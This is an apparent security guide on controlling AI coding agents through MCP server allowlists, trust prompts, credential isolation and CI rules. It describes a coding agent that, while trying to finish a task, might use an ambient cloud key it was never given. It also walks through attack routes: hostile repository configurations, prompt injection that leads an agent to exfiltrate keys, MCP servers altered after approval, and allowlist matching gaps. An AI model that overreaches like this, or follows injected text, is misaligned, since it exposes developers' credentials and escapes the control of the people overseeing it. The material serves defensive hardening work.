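# Enterprise controls for AI coding agents: MCP server allowlists, credential isolation and unattended CI runs

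## Coding agents, MCP servers and the credentials within their reach

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, runs commands and edits code to finish a task. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex CLI from OpenAI, Gemini CLI from Google and GitHub Copilot. A developer types a request such as "fix the failing login test", and the program passes it to the model. The model generates a request for a file or a command, the program carries it out and sends back the output, and this repeats until the task is finished. The program runs under the developer's user account, so the agent can read, delete or log in to whatever the developer can, unless something outside the agent stops it.

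Organisations mostly rely on three controls to restrict coding agents. An allowlist specifies what may run and blocks everything else, an approach also called "deny by default" (a denylist blocks only what it lists). Isolation prevents the agent from accessing files, network connections and stored credentials. Rules for continuous integration (CI) cover agents that work in automated pipelines, where nobody is present to answer questions.

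### From starting the agent to the first prompt

Suppose a developer clones a repository, moves into its folder and starts Claude Code. The program begins by reading configuration. Some of it comes from the developer's home directory, including a file in which, as Anthropic documented in October 2026, Claude Code records account details, personal server definitions and the folders the developer has trusted. Some comes from the repository: `.claude/settings.json` for the team's settings, `CLAUDE.md` for standing instructions to the model, and `.mcp.json` for helper programs. Codex CLI has its own equivalents. According to Vaughan (2026), in *Before the First Prompt*, version 0.147.0 loads `.codex/config.toml` from a trusted folder, along with the project's hooks, server definitions and plugin manifests. (A hook is a command that the agent runs by itself when some event occurs, such as the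 start of a session.)

Next, before the developer has typed anything to the model, the agent starts other processes. It launches helper programs, runs any startup hooks, and may call Git to check the state of the repository. Each of these runs as the developer, because an operating system gives a new process the identity of the process that started it. The new process normally also gets a copy of its parent's environment variables, the named values that a shell keeps in memory and passes to programs.

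In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the developer before editing a file or running any command outside a built-in set of read-only commands. By November 2026, interactive terminal sessions started in auto mode instead, in which a separate classifier model reviews actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Both modes control whether a command runs, but neither limits what the command can access once it is running. Anthropic states that a shell command the developer approves can write anywhere the developer's account can. Limiting that access requires a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces on what a process can read, write and contact.

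### Local and remote MCP servers

The helper programs mostly use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic released it in November 2024 because every new data source needed its own custom connection, according to the company's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. In 2025 Anthropic donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, under the Linux Foundation.

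An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. A server for an issue tracker might offer one tool that fetches a ticket and another that closes it. As the Model Context Protocol project describes the exchange, the agent asks the server for its list of tools, and the server returns a name, a plain-language description and an input format for each. The agent merges the lists from all its servers and shows them to the model. When the model picks a tool, the agent sends the call to the right server and adds the result to the conversation. Whoever runs a server can therefore write text that the model will read, first in the tool descriptions and then in every result.

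A server definition is short. This one, which Scrimba's *How to Add MCP to Claude Code [2026]* uses as an example, gives the agent a browser to drive for testing web pages:

```json
"playwright": {
  "type": "stdio", "command": "npx",
  "args": ["-y", "@playwright/mcp@latest"]
}
```

The first word, `playwright`, is a label chosen by whoever writes the file, and nothing ties it to the program that runs. The `type` field sets how the agent and server communicate. With `stdio`, the agent starts the server as a process on the same machine and exchanges messages over its standard input and output. `command` is the program to start, here `npx`, which fetches a package from the public npm registry and runs it. `args` holds the arguments passed to `npx`. The first, `-y`, accepts the installation prompt in advance, and the rest names the package. The ending `@latest` selects the publisher's most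 recent release, so the code that runs can change even if this line in the repository doesn't.

A local server is an MCP server that the agent starts on its own machine (many documents call it a stdio server). It has the full permissions of the developer's account from the moment it starts. Adversa AI, a security company, noted in its TrustFall report that in Claude Code the server's code runs before the agent calls any tool. The protocol's maintainers do not treat this as a flaw. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* says a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", and anyone who wants to run such a server with fewer privileges has to enforce that separately.

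An agent reaches a remote server over the network at a URL. The server's definition has `"type": "http"` and a `url` in place of the local server's command. For the July 2026 protocol revision, the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) specifies that each message travels as a web request to a single address. The server's code runs on somebody else's machine and cannot open files on the laptop. It receives whatever the agent sends, and most remote servers also require a sign-in or an access token, which lets them act with that login's permissions. For example, a remote server for a company's issue tracker can do whatever the token permits in that tracker.

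Connecting to a remote MCP server can still run a command on the developer's machine. In Claude Code, the definition of a remote server can include a `headersHelper`, a local command that produces login headers each time the agent connects. Anthropic puts some limits on these helpers. As of November 2026, a helper that comes from a repository runs without the credential variables in the developer's environment. Administrators who approve remote servers on the assumption that they run nothing locally will overlook this command.

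### Settings, trust prompts and runs with nobody watching

Managed settings are configuration that an administrator sets and users and repositories cannot override. Claude Code takes them from a file on the machine, device-management software or Anthropic's admin console. GitHub has a similar file for Copilot, and in September 2026 GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* recommended that file as the way to set an allowlist.

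User settings apply to every project that one developer opens. They are stored in that developer's home directory, so a repository cannot supply them.

Project settings are configuration files stored in a repository, so anyone who can change the repository can change them. In Claude Code, they normally override user settings when both set the same key. This helps a team keep everyone on the same model, but it can weaken security, so Anthropic has been adding exceptions. Since version 2.1.257, for instance, a repository can no longer turn on the mode that skips permission prompts.

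A coding agent shows a trust prompt before it loads the configuration of a folder it has not seen. Claude Code applies a repository's rules forbidding commands immediately, but applies its rules permitting commands only after the user accepts the prompt. Gemini CLI holds back more until the user trusts the folder. According to Gemini CLI's *Trusted Folders* (as of August 2026), it connects to no MCP servers in an untrusted folder and loads no `.env` files, which often contain a project's keys and passwords.

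A headless run, which the `-p` flag starts in Claude Code, has no person at the terminal. As Anthropic documented in September 2026, such a run shows no trust prompt and no approval prompt for MCP servers. By default, it still runs the project's hooks and connects its MCP servers, even in a folder that nobody has trusted.

CI runs scripted jobs automatically when something happens in a repository, such as someone opening a pull request. The machine that executes the job is called the runner, and an agent's work there is called a headless run. On GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, everything in a job shares one trust domain by default. GitHub's *Under the hood* describes tokens and server keys stored in environment variables and configuration files that every process on the machine can see.

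### What one laptop holds

An ambient credential is a key, token or login that any process can use merely because it runs as a given user or on a given machine. An ordinary laptop, such as one used by a back-end developer who works on Linux, has many of them.

Her shell startup file exports an `NPM_TOKEN` for publishing packages and an `API_KEY` for an internal service, so every program she starts from a terminal has both in its environment. `~/.aws/credentials` still contains the company cloud account key she set up two years ago for a migration, and `~/.ssh` contains the private key she uses to push code. She has also logged in to `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool, so a program can act as her by running `gh`, without reading the token. The agent also has its own login, which Claude Code on Linux stores in a file that only her account can read.

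She has done nothing unusual here. File permissions of this kind protect her files from other users of the machine, but not from her own programs, which include the agent, the local servers it starts and the test scripts it runs. The damage can also extend beyond the laptop, because the cloud key still gives access to everything it did during the migration, which may well include production.

A repository's MCP server definitions can also refer to these values by environment variable name. Claude Code allows this so that a team can share a definition file without putting secrets in it. Because a repository could use such references to send a developer's credentials to a server it specifies, Claude Code treats certain variables as empty in a remote server's address and headers. These include `NPM_TOKEN` but not `API_KEY`, whose value is still sent (November 2026). Like any denylist, this one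 blocks only the names the vendor thought to include.

### Four routes to harm

The most direct route is a hostile repository configuration. An attacker puts a command in a file that the agent acts on at startup, and a developer opens the repository. Datadog Security Labs showed in August 2026 that this worked in both Codex and Claude Code once the developer had accepted the trust prompt. In Codex, the repository's MCP configuration was enough to start the attacker's process, without a model response or approval of a shell command. A safer model would not prevent this, because the process starts before the model receives a request. The attacker may be a stranger who publishes an attractive sample project, or someone whose pull request a colleague checks out to review.

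Prompt injection works through the model, which follows text in something the agent reads as if it were an instruction. The text might be in a web page, a bug report or a tool's output, so an attacker may only need permission to post a comment. GitHub warns that a prompt-injected agent with a shell on a runner can search configuration files, SSH keys, the state of running processes and workflow logs, then upload what it finds or hide it in a public issue. Vendors have added filters and approval steps, but Anthropic concedes that no system is completely immune. Defenders do better to assume that some injections will succeed and to work out what the agent could reach when one does.

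An MCP server can be malicious from the start or become malicious after someone has approved it. A local server can change with a single new package version, as the `@latest` example suggests. A remote server's operator can change it even more easily, because the protocol lets a server change its tools while connected. Claude Code fetches the new tool list when the server announces a change. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* cites a 2025 finding by Elastic Security Labs that most MCP clients do not ask the user again when tool descriptions change. Official catalogues provide less assurance than they appear to. Anthropic, for example, checks the connectors in its directory against listing criteria but does not audit their security.

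The last route involves no attacker. An agent may overreach simply because it is trying to finish its task. GitHub's engineers, who build for this case, write that agents pursue their tasks "by any means" and have "a surprisingly deep toolbox of tricks". Suppose someone tells an agent to get a deployment test passing, and the test fails for lack of access. If the environment contains a working cloud key, the agent might plausibly use it, and the model may classify this as good problem-solving. Bugs also belong to this route, and the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists irrecoverable data loss from faults in legitimate servers among the risks of running them locally.

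An allowlist controls what can start, so it does little when an approved agent does the wrong thing with approved tools. Isolation limits what a process can reach, whatever the cause of its misbehavior, but it can't control what a remote server does with data it has already received. CI rules apply only in the pipeline. The table shows how each control applies to each route.

| Route to harm | Allowlist | Isolation | CI rules |
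|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile repository configuration | Refuses unlisted servers, but not hooks or environment settings | Limits what the started process can reach | Keep the repository's configuration from loading |
| Prompt injection | Little effect, beyond fewer tools to misuse | Leaves fewer secrets to find and fewer places to send them | Restrict who can trigger a run and what it can write |
| Malicious or altered MCP server | Refuses unknown servers; can miss a change in an approved one | Contains a local server only if the server runs inside the sandbox | Load only the servers that the job names |
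| Overreach with no attacker | Little effect | Removes the credentials and paths the agent might try | Hold changes for checking before they take effect |

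## What accepting a trust prompt sets in motion

A developer who opens a hostile repository on a workstation can usually stop it only by refusing the trust prompt. Accepting the prompt lets the agent act on the repository's whole configuration, and in several agents it also covers anything anyone adds to that configuration later. Developers can't easily tell either from the prompt.

### Four prompts compared

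In *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report from Adversa AI, Rony Utevsky tested four command-line agents: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. The test repository defined its own local MCP server, which only opened the calculator. In all four agents, the server started as soon as the user accepted the trust prompt. All four preselected the accepting answer, so pressing Enter was enough, but they showed the user different information beforehand.

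| Agent (May 2026) | Prompt mentions MCP servers? | Prompt lists each server? | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.129 | No | No | Yes, I trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Yes |

Before version 2.1, Claude Code's trust prompt included a warning that `.mcp.json` could run code and an option to trust the folder with its MCP servers turned off. Anthropic removed both. The new prompt read "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?", followed by a notice that the agent would be able to "read, edit, and execute files here".

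Gemini CLI disclosed the most. By August 2026, its documentation described a scan that runs before the prompt appears and lists the project's commands, MCP servers, hooks, skills and any settings that override the user's own. The scan also flags settings that approve tools automatically or turn off the sandbox. But according to the same documentation, the whole trust feature was off by default, so an organisation that picks Gemini CLI for its prompt should first check that `security.folderTrust.enabled` is on.

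The Cursor and Copilot rows are based only on the May test. Opening a harmless test repository in the installed version takes a few minutes, and the result is better evidence than a table several months old.

### A repository that approves its own servers

Claude Code has a second safeguard that should have caught Utevsky's repository. According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive sessions follow the folder trust prompt with a separate prompt to approve the servers in a project's `.mcp.json`.

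But a settings file can approve MCP servers in advance, so that the later approval prompt never appears. The key `enableAllProjectMcpServers` approves every server that the project defines, and `enabledMcpjsonServers` approves servers by name. Claude Code accepts both keys from `.claude/settings.json`, which is part of the repository. An attacker can therefore define a server in one file and approve it in another, and a developer who accepts the trust prompt is never asked about the server. A team that has agreed on an issue-tracker server may also use these keys legitimately, to save each new colleague from having to approve it again.

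A third key, `permissions.allow`, can approve individual tool calls in advance, including calls to an MCP server. It is less direct, because nothing happens until the model calls the tool.

Anthropic was already stricter with other settings keys. *Settings files and precedence* notes that a few never take effect from a repository file. In version 2.1.129, a repository could request `bypassPermissions`, the mode that skips permission prompts, but the user saw a red warning with "No, exit" selected. Utevsky argues that this mode was better protected even though it is less dangerous than starting an MCP server. With permission prompts off, a harmful command still runs only if the model issues it, whereas a server's code runs as soon as the server starts.

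In November 2026, Claude Code still ignored the two MCP approval keys in a folder the user had not trusted and applied them once the user accepted the trust prompt. Anthropic has tightened the rules around these keys. Since version 2.1.207, for example, approvals in an uncommitted `.claude/settings.local.json` also take effect in a new folder only after the user accepts the prompt. Anthropic has also continued to bar other keys from project settings one at a time. On 5 October 2026, it stopped project settings from turning on the agent's browser control, but its release notes from then until 10 November contain no similar change for the MCP approval keys.

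### Three earlier fixes

Utevsky sees TrustFall as the fourth case of Claude Code accepting dangerous settings from the repository. Anthropic fixed the other three between October 2025 and March 2026. Each has a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw.

CVE-2025-59536 let code in a project run before the user accepted Claude Code's trust prompt. According to OpenCVE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025), its severity was 8.7 out of 10 and version 1.0.111 fixed it. From that version on, Claude Code waited for the user's answer before starting the project's MCP servers.

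CVE-2026-21852 allowed a repository to redirect Claude Code's model requests to an attacker's address. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, Claude Code sent requests to that address before showing the trust prompt, potentially exposing the user's API key. Version 2.0.65 fixed the vulnerability, and by Utevsky's account it did so by stopping project settings from changing the address.

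CVE-2026-33068 let a repository skip the trust prompt by setting `bypassPermissions` in its project files. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.53. Utevsky's report lists the setting as blocked from project files after that fix, but also shows that version 2.1.129 still read it from there, behind the red warning. Project files could still set it until version 2.1.257.

All three flaws let a repository act before the developer had answered the trust prompt, or without any prompt. The fixes made the agent wait for an answer, so security still depends heavily on the developer's judgment.

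### Whether "yes" amounts to consent

Anthropic reviewed the TrustFall report and declined to treat the behavior it describes as a vulnerability. In Anthropic's view, the trust prompt is the security boundary for all of a project's configuration, and a user who accepts it has consented to everything in that configuration, including `.mcp.json`. On this view, CVE-2025-59536 crossed the boundary only because code ran before the user accepted the prompt.

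Asking developers to trust the repository as a whole is reasonable, because those who do usually go on to install its dependencies and run its tests, which can also run arbitrary code. A prompt that mentioned only MCP servers might lead them to think the rest of the configuration was harmless.

Adversa accepts that Anthropic may put the boundary there, but objects that developers don't know what they are agreeing to. The prompt refers to files "here", but a local server can read SSH keys, cloud keys and other projects anywhere on the disk. Utevsky argues that a reasonable user takes "trust this folder" to mean trusting the code inside it, and would not expect a program to start silently with access to everything outside it. Anthropic's older prompt explained the risk and offered a way to open the project without it. On the red warning for `bypassPermissions`, Anthropic replied that the two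 settings act on different surfaces, and that extra protection on one does not mean the other lacks a boundary.

Adversa has the stronger argument about the prompt's wording, since an earlier version of the same product gave users more information. Better wording would probably achieve less than its supporters hope, though. According to Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026), a developer who declines cannot use Claude Code in that folder at all. Someone who has just cloned a project to work on it with the agent therefore has an obvious reason to accept. Neither company measured how often developers refuse.

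### What runs before the first request

Datadog Security Labs found ways to run code between the trust prompt and the developer's first request. One of them would not have appeared in a complete list of MCP servers. Datadog excluded hooks because reviewers already know to look for them. In Codex, it used the project's MCP configuration, as described earlier.

Claude Code calls Git at startup to gather information about the repository. An environment setting in the project settings could change where Claude Code looked for Git, so that it ran a file from the repository instead. That file could then call the real Git, and the session would continue as normal.

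Anthropic has since changed part of this behaviour. From 9 November 2026, when Claude Code on Windows searches its list of folders for programs such as Git, it skips entries given relative to the current folder. The release note covers Windows only. Datadog notes that Git is one example, because Bash, Node.js and Python each have environment variables that can make them load code.

Attackers already persuade developers to trust malicious projects. Datadog cites a campaign, described by Microsoft, in which fake recruiters convinced developers to clone and trust such projects, and VS Code then ran a task from the project. In another case, three malicious npm packages installed Claude Code hooks that ran whenever someone reopened an affected project.

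OpenAI has added a defence against hostile hooks. Codex 0.122.0 stopped loading hooks from untrusted projects. Version 0.129.0 added a second decision after the trust prompt, in which the user must review each command hook before it can run, unless it comes from managed configuration. Codex stores a hash of the approved definition, which is a short fingerprint computed from its text. If someone edits the definition, the hash changes and Codex skips the hook until the user reviews it again. Version 0.131.0 put this review on a full screen at startup.

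The hash covers the hook's definition but not the files the definition refers to. Suppose a project has a hook that runs `scripts/setup.sh` at the start of each session. A developer reads the definition, checks the script and approves the hook. If someone later rewrites the script, the definition's hash still matches, and Codex runs the new script without asking. The review also doesn't apply to MCP servers, which is why Datadog's Codex test worked without a hook.

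### Trust that outlives what the developer saw

Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI attach trust to a folder, and that trust persists when the folder's contents change. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes an attack this allows. A developer trusts a repository whose configuration is harmless. Months later, an attacker with a colleague's stolen login changes the command behind one of the project's existing MCP servers. When the developer pulls the latest code and starts the agent, the new command runs without another trust prompt.

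Gemini CLI's prompt also offers to trust the parent folder. A developer who keeps all projects in one folder and chooses this option also trusts every repository they later clone there.

Switching branches has the same effect. In the case Immersive Labs tested, the maintainer of an open-source project has already trusted their own repository. A stranger sends a pull request, and the maintainer checks out its branch and opens Claude Code to help review it. The MCP server defined in the pull request starts before the maintainer types anything, even if nobody has signed in to Claude Code. Immersive saw no second prompt. Anthropic documents one for project servers, so the result may depend on approvals already in the machine's settings.

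Anthropic told Immersive that this was working as designed, because trust covers "content subsequently checked out into it, including other branches". The prompt is not meant to protect against a malicious pull request to a trusted repository. Mindgard had reported its own findings to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in February 2026, and all three closed the reports without treating the behaviour as a vulnerability.

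OpenAI's reason was approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts stop reading them. Mindgard replies that server and hook definitions rarely change once a project is set up, so most developers would see no extra prompts in an ordinary week. It proposes that agents hash the files containing these definitions, and any scripts they refer to, and ask for approval again when something changes, showing the old and new text and who committed the change. In 2025, Cursor released a fix for a flaw of this kind, CVE-2025-54136, thirteen days after learning of it. Its editor had tied approval to a server's name, so an attacker could change the command and keep the approval.

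Anthropic and Mindgard both cite VS Code as a precedent. Mindgard quotes documentation that says users must confirm their trust when a server's configuration changes. But Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* is closer to Anthropic's description. It states that server definitions in a workspace inherit the trust given to the workspace, and it advises users to review them, "including changes made by others".

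Mindgard is probably right that the extra prompts would be rare, and asking again would catch the stolen-login case. But if a server definition fetches a package with `@latest`, a new release of that package would not change any hash of the repository's files, so it would not trigger a prompt. The developer would also still have to judge whether a change was safe.

### What an administrator can settle in advance

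An organisation can use managed settings to decide which MCP servers run, rather than leaving that to the repository and the developer who accepts the trust prompt. Better prompts would also help, but organisations don't have to wait for them. Managed settings matter even more in headless runs, where nobody sees a prompt. Few organisations seem to use them this way. Alex Polyakov, Adversa's chief technology officer, said in Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* that the company had not often seen secure managed settings in use.

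A rule about MCP servers doesn't cover hooks, environment settings or ordinary project scripts. Datadog advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment that holds no sensitive credentials. In practice, this means a virtual machine or container that the developer deletes afterwards. "Unfamiliar" should include a stranger's pull request to a repository the developer has worked on for years, because Immersive tested that case.

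Developers who only want to read the code can instead open the project in VS Code's restricted mode, which disables agents and, according to Microsoft's *Workspace Trust*, blocks the terminal by default.

Disposable environments sometimes share a folder with the host machine, which partly defeats their purpose. By default, an agent's changes to the project in Docker's agent sandboxes appear on the host immediately. Those changes can include Git hooks and editor tasks, which could later run on the host with the developer's full permissions. Docker's *Workspace trust* recommends reviewing the files like a pull request from an untrusted contributor. Cloning the repository inside the environment, with no shared folder, avoids the problem.

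Some developers will already have trusted a repository that turns out to be hostile. The agent's logs are little help then, because the repository's code may have run before the conversation began. Utevsky recommends replacing every credential the machine could reach. For the back-end developer's laptop described earlier, that means all six, including the agent's own login.

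## Writing allowlist rules that match the server and not its label

Before an agent loads an MCP server, it compares the server's definition with the allowlist in managed settings. The protection depends on which part of the definition the allowlist rules match. The command and URL determine which program starts and where data goes, but an attacker can give a server any name without changing what it does.

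An allowlist only controls whether a server definition may load. It doesn't install servers, so someone still has to define each one in a repository, in personal settings or through a plugin.

### Name, command and URL

Claude Code has two lists, `allowedMcpServers` and `deniedMcpServers`. Each entry in either list has exactly one key, which is `serverName`, `serverCommand` or `serverUrl`.

`serverName` matches the label in the configuration file, such as `playwright` in the earlier example. A hostile repository can include a server labeled `github`, and a rule that allows `github` will accept it. Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization* warns that a name entry is "not a security control" in either list. Some products can match local servers only by name, as Cline, a coding agent for code editors, did as of late 2026. Matching by name prevents accidents, but it won't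 stop somebody who knows which names are on the list.

`serverCommand` matches the command and arguments that start a local server. Claude Code requires every argument to match, in the same order, so an entry for `["npx", "-y", "server"]` matches neither `npx server` nor the same command with `--flag` added.

This exactness strengthens an allowlist but weakens a denylist. A developer has to request a server again if an allowlist entry misses a harmless variation of it, whereas a harmful variation that a denylist entry misses gets through. GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*, the reference for Copilot's policy file, has a sample rule that denies a file-access server when its last argument is `/`, meaning the whole disk. The rule doesn't match the same server started with `/home`, so only an allowlist would stop it.

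`serverUrl` matches the address of a remote server and accepts `*` as a wildcard. Claude Code ignores case in the hostname but not in the path. A pattern with no path covers every path, so `https://mcp.example.com` is no narrower than `https://mcp.example.com/*`.

According to Anthropic, a pattern that gives no port covers only the default port if its hostname is spelled out in full (443 for `https`, 80 for `http`), but covers every port if its hostname contains a `*`. So `https://mcp.example.com/*` doesn't match a server at `mcp.example.com:8443`, but `https://*.example.com/*` does.

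A wildcard hostname suits a domain where the company controls every subdomain, but it is a bad choice for a hosting provider's domain, where any customer can register one. A rule such as `http://localhost:*/*` is also risky because it lets the agent connect to any program listening on the developer's own machine, and no command rule checks how that program started.

### How Claude Code reaches a verdict

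As of version 2.1.305, Claude Code runs three checks before it loads a server. It repeats them when a user reconnects a server or turns a disabled one back on.

1. It merges the lists. Allowlist entries from managed, user and project settings go into one allowlist, and denylist entries go into one denylist. By default, then, a developer or a repository can add to the administrator's allowlist. The managed setting `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` discards every allowlist except the managed one. Denylists still merge, so developers can always block more.
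2. It checks the denylist. A match on name, command or URL blocks the server, and nothing overrides that.
3. It checks the allowlist. If no settings file contains one, the server loads. Otherwise a remote server needs a matching URL entry and a local server needs a matching command entry. A name entry counts for local servers only when the allowlist has no command entries, and for remote servers only when it has no URL entries.

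Adding one command entry therefore makes every name entry useless for local servers, which is usually what an administrator wants, but it doesn't affect remote servers. If an allowlist contains one command entry and the name `github`, a local server called `github` has to match the command, but a remote server called `github` can be at any address.

An allowlist with no entries for a type of server blocks every server of that type. For example, an allowlist that contains only URLs blocks all local servers, and one that contains only commands blocks all remote servers.

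Some servers are exempt from the allowlist check but still subject to the denylist. They include Claude Code's built-in servers, such as its browser control and its link to a running editor, and most servers that the organisation deploys. Servers that run inside the application that started the session, such as connectors in the Claude desktop app, are exempt from all three checks. Administrators control the desktop connectors from the organisation's claude.ai settings instead.

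### Missing lists and empty lists

In Claude Code, if the `allowedMcpServers` key is missing, every server can load unless the denylist blocks it. If the key is set to an empty list, `[]`, only the organisation's own servers and the built-in ones can load. A missing or empty `deniedMcpServers` list blocks nothing.

If an administrator deletes the whole allowlist key, the restriction disappears and probably nobody will report it. Removing the last entry but leaving the empty brackets blocks every MCP server for everyone, which developers will report within the hour.

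GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex also block MCP servers when the allowlist is empty, although Copilot still permits its built-in servers. Gemini CLI and Cline allow any server when the list is empty. Anyone who copies a policy from one product to another should first check how the new product handles an empty allowlist.

### One policy applied to eight servers

This policy has four allowlist entries and one denylist entry. The lock in the first line stops developers and repositories from adding to the allowlist.

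```json
{
  "allowManagedMcpServersOnly": true,
  "allowedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "https://mcp.example.com/*" },
    { "serverUrl": "https://*.internal.example.com/*" },
    { "serverCommand": ["npx", "-y", "@example/tickets@2.4.1"] },
    { "serverName": "github" }
  ],
  "deniedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "https://staging.internal.example.com:*/*" }
  ]
}
```

Suppose developers and repositories define the following servers.

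| Name in the definition | Command or URL | Loads? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `docs` | `https://mcp.example.com/v1` | Yes | Matches the first URL entry |
| `docs-test` | `https://mcp.example.com:8443/v1` | No | The entry spells out the hostname and gives no port, so it covers only port 443 |
| `wiki` | `https://wiki.internal.example.com:8443/mcp` | Yes | The wildcard hostname covers every subdomain and every port |
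| `staging` | `https://staging.internal.example.com:8443/mcp` | No | Matches the wildcard entry, but the denylist takes priority |
| `tickets` | `npx -y @example/tickets@2.4.1` | Yes | Matches the command and every argument |
| `tickets-debug` | `npx -y @example/tickets@2.4.1 --verbose` | No | Has one extra argument |
| `github` | `node server.js` | No | The name matches, but names don't count for local servers once the list has a command entry |
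| `tickets-eu` | `npx -y @example/tickets@2.4.1`, plus its own environment values | Yes | Claude Code doesn't compare environment values |

The denylist entry needs its `:*` because it would otherwise cover only port 443. The staging server on port 8443 would then load through the allowlist's wildcard entry.

The `github` entry has no effect while the list also has command and URL entries, but it is still dangerous to leave there. If the company retires its ticket server and an administrator deletes the only command entry, name entries will apply to local servers again. The server called `github` that runs `node server.js`, which the policy used to block, will then load. It is safer to keep names out of an allowlist.

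A server can also fail to load for reasons unrelated to the policy. Anthropic documents a common case, in which the server's definition has a `url` but no `type`. Claude Code treats a definition without a `type` as local, so it skips the server and reports a configuration error. Administrators who check for that error first can avoid rewriting a correct rule.

### What an exact match leaves out

The last row of the table shows the most serious gap. A local server's definition can include an `env` block, which sets environment variables for the process that Claude Code starts. Anthropic confirms that the allowlist check ignores this block. As noted earlier, such variables can make Node.js and other runtimes load extra code, so a repository can define a server with exactly the approved command and still affect which code runs.

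An administrator can close this gap by setting both the server's command and its environment values in `managed-mcp.json`, a file of server definitions that the organisation installs on each machine. The file also blocks servers that users add themselves, so it suits a company with a small, stable set of servers better than one where every team has its own.

PromptArmor's *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins* lists `CLAUDE_CODE_MCP_ALLOWLIST_ENV`, which starts local servers with a small baseline environment plus any variables the server's definition adds. The setting keeps the developer's exported keys away from the server, but it still passes on the values in the definition, which a hostile repository controls.

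Claude Code also compares only the text of a command, without checking which program it runs. An entry for `["node", "server.js"]` uses a relative path, so in practice it can approve any file named `server.js` in the folder where the server starts, including one supplied by a repository. With a bare command such as `python`, the program that runs depends on which folders the machine searches. Absolute paths avoid both problems, provided developers can't write to the folders involved. Matching the command text also doesn't show whether a package downloaded by `npx` is safe, so whoever approves and pins the package needs to check that.

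For remote servers, the entry matches only the URL. Neither list has a key for matching the `headersHelper` command described earlier, so a server definition with an approved URL can also run a local command. Servers that an organisation provides through the managed setting `managedMcpServers` avoid this, because Claude Code rejects any entry there that contains a `headersHelper`.

### Variables in policy entries

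Home folders differ between developers, so an administrator may want to write `["${HOME}/bin/server"]` instead of a separate entry for each person. Claude Code fills in variables in both the allowlist entry and the server definition before comparing them, so the entry matches a definition that uses `${HOME}` or one that spells out the full path. It never fills in variables in server names. On Windows, the variable has to be one that exists there, such as `${USERPROFILE}`.

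Project settings can also set environment variables, so a repository could change what an approved entry means if Claude Code took the policy's values from the same place as the server's. Since version 2.1.219, Claude Code has filled in the server's definition from the live environment of the running program, and the policy entry from the environment in which Claude Code started, plus any values from managed settings.

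Claude Code handles variables differently in allowlists and denylists, and errs toward blocking when a variable causes a problem. If filling in a variable would change the scheme, host or path scope of a URL entry, Claude Code ignores the entry in an allowlist but still applies it in a denylist. If a variable in a denylist entry had no value at startup and the entry has no default, Claude Code can take the value from settings outside the repository, which can only make the entry match more servers.

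If a policy entry contains a variable, a developer can still change what the entry matches by setting that variable in the shell before starting Claude Code. Anthropic recommends literal commands and URLs for any entry that an organisation relies on for enforcement. `${HOME}` is also weak because it points to a folder that the developer, and every program running as the developer, can write to.

Servers in `managed-mcp.json` normally skip the allowlist, but Claude Code checks any that use a variable in the command, arguments, URL or headers, because part of the definition then comes from the user's environment. Before version 2.1.259, it checked every server in that file whenever an allowlist existed. Some administrators relied on this to block certain managed servers. After an upgrade, those servers start loading without notice unless a denylist entry blocks them.

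### How other agents match servers

Four other products do the same job, but they differ in how they decide whether two servers are the same. The table shows their behaviour as their vendors documented it in 2026.

| Product | Local server | Remote server | Empty allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Exact command and arguments | URL with wildcards | Blocks all but built-in servers and the organisation's own |
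| GitHub Copilot | Exact command and arguments | URL with wildcards | Blocks all but built-in servers |
| Codex | Name and command | Name and URL | Blocks all |
| Gemini CLI (preview feature) | No local entries | Name, then the administrator's URL replaces the user's | No restriction |
| Cursor | Command and arguments as one string, with wildcards | URL with wildcards | Not specified |

Copilot's rules look almost the same as Claude Code's, down to the key names. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* confirms that in VS Code, too, name rules have no effect on local servers if the allowlist contains any command rules, or on remote servers if it contains any URL rules. GitHub says only that a server must match at least one entry, so an administrator who mixes names with stricter rules should test the result in both Copilot CLI and VS Code, or leave the names out.

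Copilot does not expand anything in a command rule, so the `${HOME}` entry above would not work there. VS Code resolves variables in the server's own definition, then checks the resulting command or URL against the policy again.

Copilot converts URLs to a standard form before comparing them. It lowercases the scheme and host, converts international characters to their plain-text encoding, decodes any percent-encoded characters in the host and drops the default port. It also stops a wildcard in the hostname from matching past the first slash. Otherwise, a pattern meant for a company's subdomains could match an outside address that had the company's domain in its path.

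Codex asks for two things at once. In `requirements.toml`, the file for rules that users can't override, each approved server has a name and an identity, and OpenAI's *Managed configuration* specifies that both must match. A forged name fails because the identity is wrong. For a local server, however, the documented identity contains only the command:

```toml
[mcp_servers.docs]
identity = { command = "codex-mcp" }
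```

OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol* shows that a server definition keeps its arguments, environment values and working directory in separate fields. As documented, an entry that approves `npx` under the name `docs` would therefore seem to approve any package `npx` can fetch, as long as the developer names the server `docs`. Organisations that use Codex should approve single-purpose programs installed under their own paths rather than general launchers such as `npx`, `node` or `python`.

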